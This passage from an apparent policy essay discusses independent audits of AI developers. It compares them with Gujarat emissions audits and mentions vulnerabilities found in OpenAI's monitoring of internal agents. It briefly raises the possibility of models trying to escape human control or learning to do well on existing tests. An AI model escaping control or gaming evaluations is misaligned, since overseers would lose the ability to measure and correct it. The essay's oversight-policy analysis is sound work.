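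According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped one of METR's planned checks partway through, before METR reached a conclusion. Plants in the Gujarat trial could not tell their auditors to skip a smokestack. The dropped check covered how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but the result would have helped outsiders judge whether its spending matches its claims about safety.

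METR handled one of its own conflicts better. A member of its team had talked to Anthropic about a job during the period, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and also had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

OpenAI has allowed similar scrutiny. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

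AI evaluators also lack an agreed measure like the one available to an engineer in Gujarat, who could put a probe into a smokestack and compare the reading with a legal limit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because the companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone could verify. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and a model may have learned to do well on existing tests. Cotra works at METR, so this caution goes against her employer's interest. Until better measures exist, reviews depend more on the reviewer's judgment, so it matters more who chose the reviewer.

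Outsiders could still settle disputes over redactions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Congress should ask to see METR's full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A less confrontational option would be a government office that reads the unredacted version and rules on each deletion, as a judge does when a company claims a document contains trade secrets.

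Developers could also copy the Gujarat system for choosing and paying reviewers. If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year into a common fund, its annual income would be about six times what METR spent in 2024. The fund could choose reviewers by lot from qualified evaluators who have no business with the company under review, and pay a second team to repeat part of each review. Karnofsky worries that a company has little recourse against an unreasonable reviewer, because it can't argue in public about secret details. A second team with the same access would protect the company from an unreasonable review and the public from a lenient one.
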